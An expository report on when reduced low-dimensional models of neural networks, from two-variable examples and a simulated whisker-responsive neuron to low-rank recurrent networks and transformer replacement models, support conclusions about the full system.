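# Whether reduced low-dimensional models of neural networks license conclusions about the full network

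## What a reduced model is, and what claims it can carry

A reduced model of a neural network is a small system of equations that researchers study in place of the network. A network may have from a hundred to many billions of variables, too many for anyone to solve its equations by hand or plot its behaviour. Researchers can do both for a system with two or three variables, and can often prove theorems about it. Physicists, chemists and engineers have long worked this way, and neural network researchers have adopted their methods. In all these fields, a theorem about the small system must still be shown to hold for the large one.

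The full network, or full system, is the network or equation, with all its variables, that someone wants to draw a conclusion about. The reduced model has far fewer variables or parts. The discarded part is whatever the full system has that the reduced model lacks. A truncation is a reduction that removes variables, directions or components, usually by setting them to zero. A conclusion carries over if its truth in the reduced model, together with stated conditions, implies that it is true of the full system.

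### What changes in a network

Reduction applies to any system whose state changes by a fixed rule, and neural networks have such a state in at least three senses.

The state of a recurrent network is a vector of activities x, which the network updates using the previous value of x and an input u. In discrete time, the update rule is typically x(t+1) = φ(Wx(t) + Uu(t) + b), where W and U are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset and φ is a simple nonlinear function. In continuous time, the rule is dx/dt = R(x, u).

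A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents a text as a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and changes these vectors layer by layer. The state is the whole list, and depth plays the role of time. Each layer combines four parts:

- Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the tokens it can see. The weights are positive, sum to one and depend on how well the vectors match.
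- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that transforms each token's vector separately.
- A skip connection adds the input of a part to its output, so that x becomes x + F(x) and not F(x) alone.
- Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread.

Removing part of a network, such as its skip connections or MLPs, truncates the model just as removing a variable does. For example, the theorem on rank collapse, in which all the token vectors become alike, is about attention without skip connections or MLPs.

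Training is the third case. There the state is the set of weights, and the learning algorithm is the rule that changes them.

### Three kinds of reduction

Write the full state as a kept part y and a discarded part z, each of which may be one number or many:

y′ = f(y, z)
z′ = g(y, z)

The prime denotes the rate of change. For a system that moves in steps, read it as the next value.

A reduction is exact if y evolves independently of z, meaning that f does not depend on z. Chemists call this exact lumping, and Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues (2026), in *Lumping of reaction networks*, give the general condition. Let x be the full state, with x′ = F(x), and let the matrix T pick out the kept quantities, y = Tx. The reduction is exact if and only if TF(x) = G(Tx) for some function G, and the reduced model is then y′ = G(y). Their simplest example is a substance X₁ that turns into X₂ while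 X₂ degrades: x₁′ = −kx₁ and x₂′ = kx₁ − ℓx₂. Keeping only x₁ is exact for any rates k and ℓ, because x₁ evolves independently of x₂. Keeping only the sum ax₁ + x₂, for a given a, is exact only when k/(k − ℓ) = a. Eilertsen and colleagues note that the exact conditions typically fail in practice. For recurrent networks, *Compressing probabilistic almost-linear recurrent networks without refitting* (2026) gives a condition under which a smaller network, driven by the same input and noise, reproduces the nonlinear activity of the full one at every step.

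Even an exact reduction to y does not describe z. If y′ = −y and z′ = z, the reduced model is exact and its solutions decay to zero, but the full state grows without limit unless z starts at zero.

In a slaved reduction, z does affect y, but z is a function of y, z = h(y), so y′ = f(y, h(y)). The states with z = h(y) form a curve or surface, and the full system must never leave it once on it. Such a set is called an invariant manifold (an invariant subspace if it is flat). In *Exact Model Reduction by a Slow-Fast Decomposition of Nonlinear Mechanical Systems*, Haller and Ponsioen (2016) also require the manifold to attract nearby trajectories and to persist under small changes to the system. The nearby trajectories must also converge to particular trajectories of the reduced model, faster than the typical rates of motion along the manifold. Without this last requirement, reducing to an attracting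 invariant manifold can still give the wrong answer. Near a resting state, for instance, the manifold of the fastest-decaying motions gives a decay rate that typical trajectories do not show, because they spend most of their approach moving along the slow directions.

Plain deletion sets z = 0 and studies y′ = f(y, 0). This is slaving with h equal to zero everywhere, so it requires g(y, 0) = 0, meaning that a system that starts with z = 0 must keep z = 0. Haller and Ponsioen observe that projection onto a chosen subspace assumes this condition, and that in nonlinear mechanical systems it almost certainly fails unless some special symmetry ensures it.

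### An example in two variables

Take

y′ = 0.1y − yz
z′ = −z + y²

On their own, y grows at rate 0.1 and z decays at rate 1. Near the origin, z is also tiny. When y is 0.01, for example, z settles below 0.0001. Because z is small and decays quickly, it looks like the variable to drop.

With z deleted, the system is y′ = 0.1y, whose solution is y(0)e^(0.1t). This proves that y grows without limit in the reduced system from every starting value except zero, but the conclusion is false of the full system. There, y can stay constant at a nonzero value only where z = 0.1 and y² = 0.1, which gives y = ±0.316. Substituting w = ln|y| turns the two equations into one, w″ + w′ + e^(2w) − 0.1 = 0, which describes a ball rolling with friction in a valley whose one lowest point is at e^(2w) = 0.1. The ball settles at that point, so every start with y ≠ 0 ends at one of these two values of y. The condition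 for deleting z fails because g(y, 0) = y² is not zero when y ≠ 0, so y produces the z that stops its growth.

A slaved reduction does much better. Because z is fast, we can approximate it by the value at which it would stop changing, z = y², which gives y′ = 0.1y − y³. The three versions compare as follows when started from y = 0.01 and z = 0.

| | y at t = 20 | y at t = 100 | Rate of return to ±0.316 after a small push |
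|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.072 | 0.316 | 0.28 |
| Slaved, z = y² | 0.072 | 0.316 | 0.20 |
| z deleted | 0.074 | 220 | no such resting state |

Up to t = 20 the three are nearly indistinguishable, and the deleted model would pass a test on data from that period with an error of about 2 per cent. The slaved model has the right resting points but returns to them too slowly, because z lags slightly behind y² in the full system. Roberts (1997), in *Low-dimensional modelling of dynamical systems*, treats a nearly identical system with an extra −2z² in the second equation. The slaving relation for that system is exact, with z = y²/1.2 when the growth rate is 0.1.

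Deleting a variable can even reverse the conclusion about stability. UBC's lecture notes *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 25* (2023) give the example y′ = y³ − yz, z′ = −z + 2y². Setting z = 0 leaves y′ = y³, so y moves away from the origin, which appears unstable. In the full system, however, z is close to 2y² near the origin, so y′ ≈ −y³ and the origin is stable.

Fluid dynamicists have met the same failure in practice. When fluid flows past a cylinder, the wake begins to oscillate, and the oscillation changes the average flow, which limits the oscillation. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2019) recounts that in a model built from four flow patterns extracted from data, the oscillation grew slowly without bound. Those patterns lacked the "shift mode", the difference between the average flow and the steady flow. A model with only three patterns, one of them the shift mode, captured the onset of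 the oscillation well, so the four-pattern model did not fail for having too few variables. The two-variable example is this mechanism without the rotation. *Low-order model for successive bifurcations of the fluidic pinball* (2018) gives the final amplitude as √(σ₁/βκ) and the shift mode as σ₁/β, where σ₁ is the growth rate and β and κ are coupling constants. With σ₁ = 0.1 and β = κ = 1, these are 0.316 and 0.1. *Stochastic modelling of a noise driven global instability in a turbulent swirling jet* (2020) points out that slaving the shift mode to the oscillation is strictly correct only in the limit where the shift mode responds instantly; otherwise the growth levels off with a delay.

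### Attractors, basins and chaos

The points y = ±0.316 are attractors, sets of states that the system settles into. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. Here one basin contains every point with positive y and the other every point with negative y, whatever the value of z. Deleting z removes both attractors.

Trained networks show the same structure. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network with 100 variables that had to report whether a chosen signal was positive or negative. With the signal on, the network had two attracting resting points, one for each answer, and an unstable resting point between them. The researchers reduced the motion to one variable, treated the other directions as determined by it, and found that the unstable point marks the border between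 the starting states that lead to each answer. The signal moves that border and so determines which answer a given starting state leads to.

An attractor can be a chaotic set instead of a single point. The state then stays within bounds forever, but two trajectories that start almost together soon no longer resemble each other. The best-known example is the Lorenz model, three equations cut from a larger model of heated fluid. The usual measure is the (largest) Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. It is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0)), where δ(t) is a very small gap between them. A positive exponent on a bounded attractor usually indicates chaos. With z deleted, the two-variable example has an exponent of +0.1, but this does not indicate chaos, because its trajectories separate only by running off to infinity. At the attractors of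 the full system the exponent is about −0.28, so deleting z changes its sign.

### Five kinds of claim

People draw at least five kinds of conclusions from reduced models, and a reduction good enough for one kind can be useless for another.

A guarantee over all inputs has the form "for every input in this set, the network never does X". A single exception refutes it, so good agreement on average doesn't support it. The reduced model has to bound everything the full network can do, including the effect of z. It also matters which system the proof starts from. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025) shows how to shrink a certain kind of recurrent network without losing its contraction (trajectories from different starts converge) or its robustness. That guarantee passes from the full network to the reduced one, so it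 doesn't help someone who has proved contraction only for the reduced network and wants to conclude it for the full one. Similarly, *On long-term boundedness of Galerkin models* (2013) proves that a nine-variable model of the cylinder wake stays bounded from every starting point of the model, but this doesn't cover every starting point of the fluid.

One case is enough to show that a failure exists, but it must occur in the full network. The runaway growth of y in the truncated example is a spurious counterexample, meaning that the reduced model fails on it and the full system does not. Often the easiest way to support a claim of failure is to run the suspect input on the full network. If nobody can do that, a proof must show that the discarded part could not have prevented the failure.

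Forecasting one trajectory requires a bound on the error up to a stated time and a correct starting value. Eilertsen and colleagues cite such a bound for nearly exact reductions. If the condition for exactness fails by a small amount ε, the error over any fixed, finite period is of order ε. Over longer periods the error can grow, and in a chaotic system it grows exponentially. The starting value is easier to overlook. Roberts gives the system y′ = y + yz, z′ = −z, where deleting z can give a wrong forecast even though the line z = 0 is invariant and attracts every trajectory. If the full system starts with z = 1, y ends up about 2.7 times as large as the truncated model forecasts from the same starting y, because z acts on y before it dies away, although y grows without limit in both.

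A reduced model can get a statistic right, such as a long-run average or the share of runs that end in a given state, even when every individual forecast fails, just as climate can be predictable when next month's weather is not. To do this, the reduced model must visit the same states as the full network, with the same frequencies. Short-term accuracy does not guarantee that. The truncated example is nearly right at t = 20 but has no finite long-run average. A one-variable model alone also cannot give the share of random starts that reach each answer, because that share depends on the size of the basins in the full state space, so Marraffa and colleagues estimated the basins there as well.

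A mechanistic claim is a claim that a particular part of the network causes a behavior. Matching outputs cannot establish it, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The slaved model y′ = 0.1y − y³ settles at the right value, but z does not appear in the equation, so y appears to limit itself. Support for a mechanistic claim has to come from an intervention, which means setting an internal variable to a chosen value and observing what follows. When z is held at zero in the full system, y grows without limit, which identifies z as the variable that stops the growth. The equation for this unlimited growth is the same one that failed to describe the full system left to itself, but it correctly describes that system when z is held at zero.

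## Building a reduced model for one chosen condition

The two-variable example came with its equations. Someone reducing a trained network or a brain cell usually starts with a simulation that has thousands of variables, and has to work out from its runs which few quantities matter. This is easier if the reduced model describes the system under only one condition, meaning one kind of input in one setting. The procedure has six steps.

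1. Choose the condition and the output that the reduced model should predict.
2. Run the full system many times under that condition, and record its inputs and outputs.
3. Group the inputs, so that inputs of the same kind count together.
4. Fit a weight for each group, choosing the weights that best predict the output.
5. Test the predictions on runs that played no part in the fitting.
6. Look at the runs where the prediction fails, add a term for whatever they have in common, and fit again, until the accuracy suffices.

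Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues (2026), in *An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins*, provide software for building a reduced model of a detailed neuron simulation under one chosen condition. The user decides which features of the input should predict which features of the output, what mathematical form the reduced model takes, and how to score it. They argue that no single form will work everywhere, because the right one may depend on the condition, the neuron and the network around it. The same research group had already worked out the method on one type of cell in the rat's brain.

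### A neuron that responds to a whisker

In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) studied which features of a neuron's input determine whether it spikes, or fires a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse. They focused on large output neurons in the barrel cortex, the area of the rat's brain that processes whisker touch. Each of these neurons receives thousands of inputs per second through synapses, the contact points with other neurons, on its dendrites, the branches that carry signals to the cell body. Its output is a series of spikes.

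Their condition was the passive deflection of a single whisker in an anaesthetised rat. Nobody can yet record every synapse of a neuron in a living animal, so the full system is itself a simulation. It consists of seven detailed neuron models, based on five cells traced from real rats. Each model divides the neuron into many compartments and computes the currents through the ion channels in each one. A model of the surrounding tissue, built on recordings from rats, supplies the synapses and their activation times. The group placed each neuron model at 81 positions, deflected nine whiskers in turn and ran 1,000 trials of every combination, or 729,000 trials per neuron model.

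They then grouped the synapses in three ways: by how long ago each was active, in bins of 1 ms; by its distance from the cell body along the dendrite, in bins of 50 μm; and by whether it was excitatory (making a spike more likely) or inhibitory. Looking back 80 ms and out to 1,300 μm, this gives about 4,000 counts at any moment. The researchers did not fit 4,000 separate weights. They made each weight the product of a temporal filter w, which depends only on the delay τ, and a spatial filter v, which depends only on the distance z:

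WNI(t) = Σ n_E(z, t−τ) w_E(τ) v_E(z) + Σ n_I(z, t−τ) w_I(τ) v_I(z)

Here n is the number of active synapses in a bin, E and I stand for excitatory and inhibitory, and the sums run over all delays and distances. The researchers call the result the weighted net input. Each filter is a sum of smooth bumps at fixed positions, and the fit adjusts only the bumps' heights.

The group scored each fit by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen trial with a spike has a higher weighted net input than a randomly chosen trial without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The group used 70 per cent of the trials for fitting and 30 per cent for testing, and excluded trials with a spike in the preceding 50 ms. Each fit covered a single millisecond after the touch. The group repeated the fit for different milliseconds and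 picked by hand one whose filters also worked well at other times. A new study would do better to make this choice on the fitting trials, so that the test trials are used only for testing.

The fitted filters weight excitatory synapses most heavily when they were active about 4 ms earlier, and inhibitory ones when they were active about 9 ms earlier. The weights fall gradually with distance and are close to zero at 500 μm. The researchers converted the weighted net input into a spike probability by grouping the fitting trials by its value and taking the share in each group that produced a spike. A weighted sum followed by a curve that maps it to a probability is a generalised linear model.

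### Adding terms until the predictions hold

With the weighted net input alone, the AUROC was 0.949. Most errors came from trials in which the neuron had spiked a few milliseconds earlier, because a neuron is harder to excite just after a spike. The researchers therefore added a spike-history term, a penalty subtracted from the weighted net input. The penalty shrinks with time since the last spike, and including it raised the AUROC to 0.990. Fitting the filters first and the penalty second was more robust than fitting both together.

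The researchers also tried to simplify the model. Giving the same weight to every synapse within 500 μm of the cell body and none to the rest reduced the AUROC to 0.955. Counting all synapses active in the last 50 ms equally reduced it to 0.959. Two distance groups, near and far, were also too few. Sorting synapses by the type of cell they came from brought no improvement, so the researchers left cell type out.

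The finished model can run by itself. At each millisecond it gives the probability of a spike, a random draw determines whether one occurs, and each spike lowers the probabilities that follow. When the group repeated the procedure on the other six neuron models, the filters and penalties had similar shapes, with small differences that largely reflected the thickness of the main dendrite.

### What the 97 per cent measures

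The best-known result of this work is that the reduced model predicts spikes with 97 per cent accuracy (96.7 before rounding). Accuracy here is the share of trials in which the reduced and detailed models agree on whether at least one spike occurs within 25 ms of the touch. The 97 per cent figure comes from the one neuron model on which the researchers developed the method. Across all seven neuron models, accuracy averaged 90.9 per cent and ranged from 85.0 to 96.7. The predicted spike times were off by 2.0 ms on average.

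These percentages mean little without a baseline, such as the score of a trivial predictor that gives the more common answer on every trial. That predictor would score 50 per cent if half the trials contained a spike, and 90 per cent if nine in ten did. The main text of the paper reports the accuracy without this baseline, but readers can calculate it from the counts in a supplementary table. Bast and colleagues have also published their code and training data.

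The main text reports results for a small group of 179 trials in which one of the neuron models had a calcium spike (a slower electrical event) in its dendrites. The neuron produced no output spike in 13 per cent of these trials, so always predicting an output spike would be 87 per cent accurate, compared with 86 per cent for the reduced model.

The model can still be informative, because accuracy penalises a model that draws its spikes at random. Suppose that, given the reduced model's features, a spike was exactly 90 per cent likely on every trial, and the model gave that probability. It would agree with the detailed neuron in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of trials, while always predicting a spike would agree in 90 per cent. The AUROC is a fairer measure here, since a constant prediction scores only 0.5. At the peak of the response, the seven models had AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.998.

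The reduced models are most accurate on statistics. The share of trials with a response, calculated for each neuron model, position and whisker, correlated at 0.97 between the reduced and detailed models. The detailed models match real rats less closely. Their average responses to the nine whiskers correlated with the recordings at 0.76, and the reduced models' at 0.77. That match is partly built in, because the researchers had scaled the strength of inhibition to fit the rats' responses to the principal whisker, the one that the simulated patch of cortex mainly serves. A claim about living neurons requires the reduced models to match the detailed ones and the detailed ones to match the animals, and the second match looks weaker.

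### Mechanisms hidden in the fitted weights

Apart from the penalty and the final curve, the reduced model only adds up weighted inputs. The detailed neurons also have many nonlinear processes, which were active during the trials. In one neuron model, calcium spikes occurred in 18 per cent of trials, and most of the current in the outer dendrites flowed through NMDA receptors, channels that pass more current once the membrane is excited. Yet the reduced model was about equally accurate, at 91 per cent when the NMDA contribution was high and 88 per cent when it was low.

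Removing NMDA receptors from the detailed model made responses to every whisker rarer, so the receptors do affect the neuron in this condition. Reduced models fitted to the altered neuron had different filters, which showed that NMDA receptors increase the influence of distant synapses and lengthen the time over which inputs add up. The original fit had absorbed these effects into its weights, much as the slaved model in the two-variable example absorbed z. Because that fit has no separate NMDA term, predicting the effect of removing the receptors requires a new one. With the receptors removed, the AUROC reached 0.99999, which suggests that their nonlinearity caused nearly all of the remaining error in that neuron.

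Reduced models can be used to test interventions on the inputs, because the weighted net input is a sum and can be split by source. When the principal whisker moves, the first contribution comes from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. When the surrounding whiskers move, most of the input comes from a type of cell deep in the cortex. Removing the touch-evoked input from these cells weakened the reduced models' responses, above all to the surrounding whiskers. Meulemeester and colleagues recount a related test in rats. Detailed simulations had predicted that silencing these cells in one column of cortex would remove that column's whisker from the set that the output neurons respond to, and drug injections had that effect.

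Bast and colleagues stress that their reduced models hold for one condition, single whiskers moved passively in anaesthetised rats. The models cannot account for bursts of several spikes in quick succession, which are more common in awake rats and also occur when many whiskers move at once. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (2025) reports recordings from 25 of these neurons during a puff of air, and 11 per cent of the responses were bursts of two or three spikes. Fruengel (2025), in *Modelling structure-function relationships from neurons to networks in the cerebral cortex*, found that bursts depend on the precise wiring between the thalamus and these neurons, combined with excitation from within the cortex. A reduced model of bursts would therefore probably have to specify which synapses come from the thalamus, although including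 cell type did not improve the models in the single-whisker condition. One of the researchers has proposed using the procedure on language models but has not tested it on one.

### Learning only the missing terms

A builder who already has a rough reduced model can keep it and fit only what it lacks. In *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2026), Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues write the model as x′ = f(x) + N(x), where f holds the known equations and N is a small neural network that learns the rest from data. After training N, they use regression to replace it with an explicit formula.

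Chaotic systems make training difficult because even a nearly correct model soon departs from the recorded trajectory, so the distance between the two is a poor measure of how good the equations are. The researchers therefore add a correction during training, K times the difference between the observed and predicted values, which pulls the model back towards the data. If the data are noise-free and some version of the model fits them perfectly, the correction does not change that fit. With noisy data or the wrong form of equation, it introduces a bias that depends on K. A model that keeps receiving corrections could also look accurate when its own equations are poor, so the final test has to reduce or remove the correction and run the explicit formula alone.

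Chesebro and colleagues used the method on a simulated population of spiking neurons. Existing equations for the average activity of such a population assume that every neuron connects to every other, but connectivity in the cortex is typically 1 to 5 per cent. The learned formula corrects for this sparser connectivity and works across a range of simulated connection probabilities. They also compared its predictions with recordings from rats and humans, but only for trends in rhythm and synchrony. Their reduced model, like the one in the whisker study, describes a simulated network.

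### Projecting a transformer's activations

In a transformer, researchers can read and change every internal variable exactly, so they can reduce the internal state directly. The simplest way is to find the few directions along which the activations vary most and discard the others.

Take the activation vectors at one place in the network for many texts, subtract their mean μ, and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are perpendicular directions in the space of activations. The diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how widely the data spread along each direction. The builder keeps the first k directions, V_k, and replaces each activation x with

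x̂ = μ + V_k V_kᵀ (x − μ)

The later layers then run on x̂. Among all projections onto k directions, this one has the smallest total squared error on the collected activations. The share of the variance it keeps is (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) divided by the sum of all squared singular values.

The projection truncates the centred activations. It gives a small system only if the builder applies it everywhere that information can pass. If the builder projects only the output of one MLP, for example, the skip connection still carries the full vector past it. In attention, the builder can project the queries and keys, so that the attention weights depend on k numbers per token.

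A projection can keep most of an activation's variance and still discard information that later layers use. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, a with variance 100 and b with variance 0.25, and the next layer computes 0.01a + b. Projecting onto the first singular vector keeps a and discards b, which preserves 99.75 per cent of the activation's variance but under 4 per cent of the result's. A builder should therefore choose k, the number of singular vectors to keep, by running the projected network and comparing its outputs with those of the full network. The singular vectors also depend on the texts used to compute them, so a projected model that is accurate on similar texts can fail on different ones.

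### Replacement models and their error terms

Another approach keeps most of the transformer and replaces the parts that are hardest to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic published one such method, circuit tracing, in 2025. It replaces the MLPs with a large set of features, which are units that are inactive on most tokens and, when active, often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or grammatical role. Each feature takes the network's state at one layer as input and adds to the predicted MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Training rewards accurate predictions of the original MLP outputs and penalises having many features active at once.

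When the MLPs were replaced throughout an 18-layer research model, its most probable next token matched the original's in about half of the cases tested. This is far better than a trivial predictor could do, since even the most common token makes up only a few per cent of ordinary text. But this match rate is too low to reproduce long passages. If matches on successive tokens were independent, ten in a row would occur about once in a thousand attempts.

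To study a single text, the researchers therefore add error terms. They run the original network on the text and record, for each layer and token, the difference between the true MLP output and the features' prediction of it. They add this difference back as a constant and fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their recorded values. The replacement then reproduces the original output exactly, but this match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence of the features' quality. A better measure of their quality is how much of the output depends on the error terms, which the features do not explain.

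The error terms hold the discarded part, z, at the value it had on one input, rather than deleting it or slaving it. If someone switches off a feature in the reduced model, the error terms and the fixed attention weights stay the same, but their counterparts in the original network might change. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested their explanations by making the corresponding change in the original network and observing its output.

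Replacement models are sparse rather than strictly low-dimensional. The largest set of features for the 18-layer model had about 10 million, many more than the number of units in the MLPs it replaced. The model is simpler because few features are active on any one token, though the active ones change from text to text. A person can follow the explanation of how the network processes a single sentence, but there is no fixed system of two or three equations to prove a theorem about.

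### Accuracy, simplicity and range

Bast and colleagues made their model both accurate and simple by restricting the range of conditions it covers. They contrast it with earlier work on a similar neuron, which needed a seven-layer artificial network to reproduce the neuron's behaviour over a wide range of inputs. That network is hardly easier to understand than the neuron itself. Textbook neuron models that add up their inputs and spike at a threshold are simple and apply to any input, but they rest on an assumed form of computation, which may be wrong.

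The builder should choose which of the three to sacrifice based on the claim they want to make. A proof usually needs a model with only a handful of variables, but a model used only to speed up simulations can keep thousands. A claim that a network fails on unusual inputs needs a model fitted or tested on such inputs, even if another model is accurate on ordinary ones. Several narrow models can together cover a wider range if the builder has a rule for telling which one applies and has tested that rule on inputs near the borders between them.

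## Reductions of recurrent networks that are exact or nearly so

Finding the whisker model's variables took hundreds of thousands of simulated trials. This fitting is unnecessary for low-rank recurrent networks, because the weight matrix already shows which few quantities drive everything else. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can point, and in a low-rank network it is far smaller than the number of neurons, N.

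### One direction, one variable

In the simplest case the rank is one:

x′ = −x + (1/N) m nᵀ tanh(x)

Here xᵢ is the input current of neuron i, tanh(xᵢ) is its firing rate, and m and n are fixed lists of N numbers. The network sums all the firing rates, weighted by n, and feeds this single sum back to each neuron i in proportion to mᵢ. The reduction takes four steps.

1. Split the state into a part along m and a remainder: x = κm + z, where κ = mᵀx/mᵀm and z is perpendicular to m.
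2. The feedback always points along m, so it adds nothing to z. This leaves z′ = −z, and z(t) = e^(−t) z(0).
3. Along m, the equation becomes κ′ = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ + zᵢ).
4. Set z = 0, which gives κ′ = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ).

Deleting z is legitimate here because if z starts at 0, it stays at 0. The two-variable example at the start of the report did not meet this condition.

If every mᵢ is 1 and every nᵢ is 2, then κ is the average of the xᵢ, and κ′ = −κ + 2 tanh κ. The fixed points are the solutions of κ = 2 tanh κ, namely 0 and about ±1.915. A small deviation from a fixed point grows or shrinks at the rate −1 + 2(1 − tanh²κ). At 0 this rate is +1, so 0 is unstable. At ±1.915 it is about −0.83, so both points are stable. The full network has the same rate along m and a rate of −1 in each of the other N − 1 directions, so the two points are stable in the full network as well.

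More generally, the fixed point at 0 becomes unstable when the overlap of m and n, mᵀn/N, exceeds 1. In the example the overlap is 2. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017) show in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* that a large enough overlap gives such a network two stable states.

Conclusions about these long-run states hold for all N neurons. Because z decays to zero from every starting point, the full network has no resting state, oscillation or other attractor off the line. On the line, a trajectory cannot return to a point it has left, and κ stays bounded because tanh stays between −1 and 1. The network therefore settles at a fixed point of the reduced equation, where neuron i fires at the rate tanh(mᵢκ).

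The reduced equation can give the wrong fixed point for a particular start. If four neurons start at 4, −1, −1 and −1, their average is 0.25, and the reduced equation leads from κ = 0.25 to +1.915. In the full network, tanh limits the effect of the one large value, so the three negative neurons outweigh it and the network settles at −1.915. Keeping the decaying term e^(−t) zᵢ(0) inside the tanh corrects this and makes the equation for κ exact from every start, but it requires the starting values of all N neurons.

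### Higher rank, outside inputs and random connections

A network of rank R has R pairs of lists m and n, and its reduction has one variable κᵣ for each pair. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives this reduction, which holds for any finite number of neurons and any values of m and n. The paper also gives a simpler version that replaces the sum over individual neurons with averages over a few populations. This version is exact only as N goes to infinity, and it assumes that the values of m and n within each population follow a Gaussian distribution.

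The rank limits what the network can do when its input is constant. A rank-one network can only settle at a fixed point. A rank-two network can also oscillate, but it cannot be chaotic, because smooth equations in two variables do not allow chaos. Chaos becomes possible at rank three. Beiran and colleagues prove that a rank-R network with enough populations can approximate any R-variable system as closely as desired over a bounded range of states. A network with a single population is much more limited and has at most one pair of stable fixed points, whatever its rank.

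Inputs add variables too. If an input of strength u(t) reaches the neurons in a fixed pattern I, perpendicular to m, the activity has a component κ_I along I:

κ_I′ = −κ_I + u(t)
κ′ = −κ + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(mᵢκ + Iᵢκ_I)

Dropping κ_I because the input has no component along m can give the wrong long-run states. In the example with mᵢ = 1 and nᵢ = 2, suppose that half the neurons receive a constant input of +1 and the other half −1. The average input is zero, so a model of κ alone still has stable states at ±1.915. In the full network, κ′ = −κ + tanh(κ + 1) + tanh(κ − 1), and the only fixed point is κ = 0, which is now stable.

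If every neuron receives its own independent input, the number of extra variables rises to N − 1 and the reduction saves nothing. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, simulated a linear network of this kind, with weights −10uuᵀ plus a weak random matrix, where u is a direction of length 1. The variance of the activity was more than 132 times smaller along u than along a random direction, even though u is the dominant direction of the weight matrix. A constant input in a random direction also produced a response more than 11 times larger than a constant input along u did.

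The feedback opposes activity along u, so a steady input of size 1 along u produces a response of 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, while in other directions the response is close to 1. A reduced model that kept only the dominant direction of the weights would keep the one direction in which this network barely responds. Wan and Rosenbaum's analysis covers small deviations from a stable resting state and excludes networks close to instability, which can behave differently.

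Random connections make the reduction inexact even without input. Suppose the weights are mnᵀ/N plus a random matrix whose entries have mean zero and variance g²/N. The feedback then has a component perpendicular to m, so a network that starts on the line leaves it. When g is small, each neuron's resting value in the example differs from κ by a random amount with standard deviation roughly 0.96g.

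Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that as g increases, activity in the other N − 1 directions grows and κ shrinks, until the activity becomes chaotic. When the random and structured connections have comparable strength, the network can fluctuate chaotically while keeping a nonzero average along m. They describe these networks using mean-field theory, which tracks a few statistics such as the mean and variance of each neuron's input. These statistics are accurate for large networks whose structured weights are small, but they do not determine the exact trajectory of any particular network.

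### Curved surfaces attached to fixed points

The example still has a one-variable model when weak random connections are added. The origin is still a fixed point with a single unstable direction. Trajectories that leave it in that direction form a curve that ends at the two displaced resting states. A trajectory on this curve stays on it, so position along the curve can replace κ. The other N − 1 quantities are now functions of that position, z = h(κ), so the reduction is slaved.

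Such a curve is a simple case of a spectral submanifold. Linearising the system at a fixed point gives a set of directions, each with its own rate of growth or decay. The directions that decay most slowly or grow span a flat subspace that is invariant for the linearised system but usually not for the full one. The spectral submanifold is the smoothest invariant surface of the full system that is tangent to this subspace at the fixed point.

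The word "smoothest" is needed because many invariant surfaces can share a tangent. In the system x′ = −x, y′ = −2.5y, every curve y = C|x|^2.5 is invariant and tangent to the x-axis at the origin, but only C = 0 gives a curve without a fractional power. The theory guarantees a unique smoothest surface if the system is smooth and the rates satisfy certain nonresonance conditions. For example, at a stable fixed point, a rate outside the chosen subspace must not equal a low-order sum of rates inside it.

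When the equations are known, the builder can write the surface as a polynomial and solve for its coefficients. In the two-variable example y′ = 0.1y − yz, z′ = −z + y², the builder substitutes z = ay² + by⁴ + … into both equations and requires that a point on the curve stays on it. The y² terms give 0.2a = 1 − a, so a = 1/1.2 = 0.83, and the y⁴ terms give b = 0.99. The reduced model's nonzero resting points are at y = ±0.346 with the first term alone and ±0.326 with both terms, compared with ±0.316 in the full system. The invariant curve is exact, but a polynomial with only a few terms approximates it and can become less accurate farther from the fixed point used for the expansion.

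Marraffa and colleagues fitted the surfaces to simulated trajectories instead, using a program called SSMLearn. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Find a fixed point of the trained network under a constant input and compute the rates around it.
2. Look for a large gap in the rates, and keep the d slowest directions before the gap.
3. Simulate the network from many starting points, and describe each state by its coordinates η along the kept directions.
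4. Fit a polynomial that gives the full state as a function of η.
5. Fit a second polynomial that gives η′ as a function of η.
6. Compare the predictions with test trajectories.

The researchers reduced three trained networks. The first is the decision network described earlier, which reports whether a chosen signal is positive or negative. The second produces a sine wave whose frequency depends on the input, and the third has to remember an angle. The table gives two approximate errors on test trajectories, the average distance between the trajectories and the fitted surface and the normalised average error of the reduced model's predicted trajectories.

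| Network and condition | Variables, full | Variables, reduced | Distance from surface | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, signal on | 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Decision, signal off | 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sine wave | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Memory | 256 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

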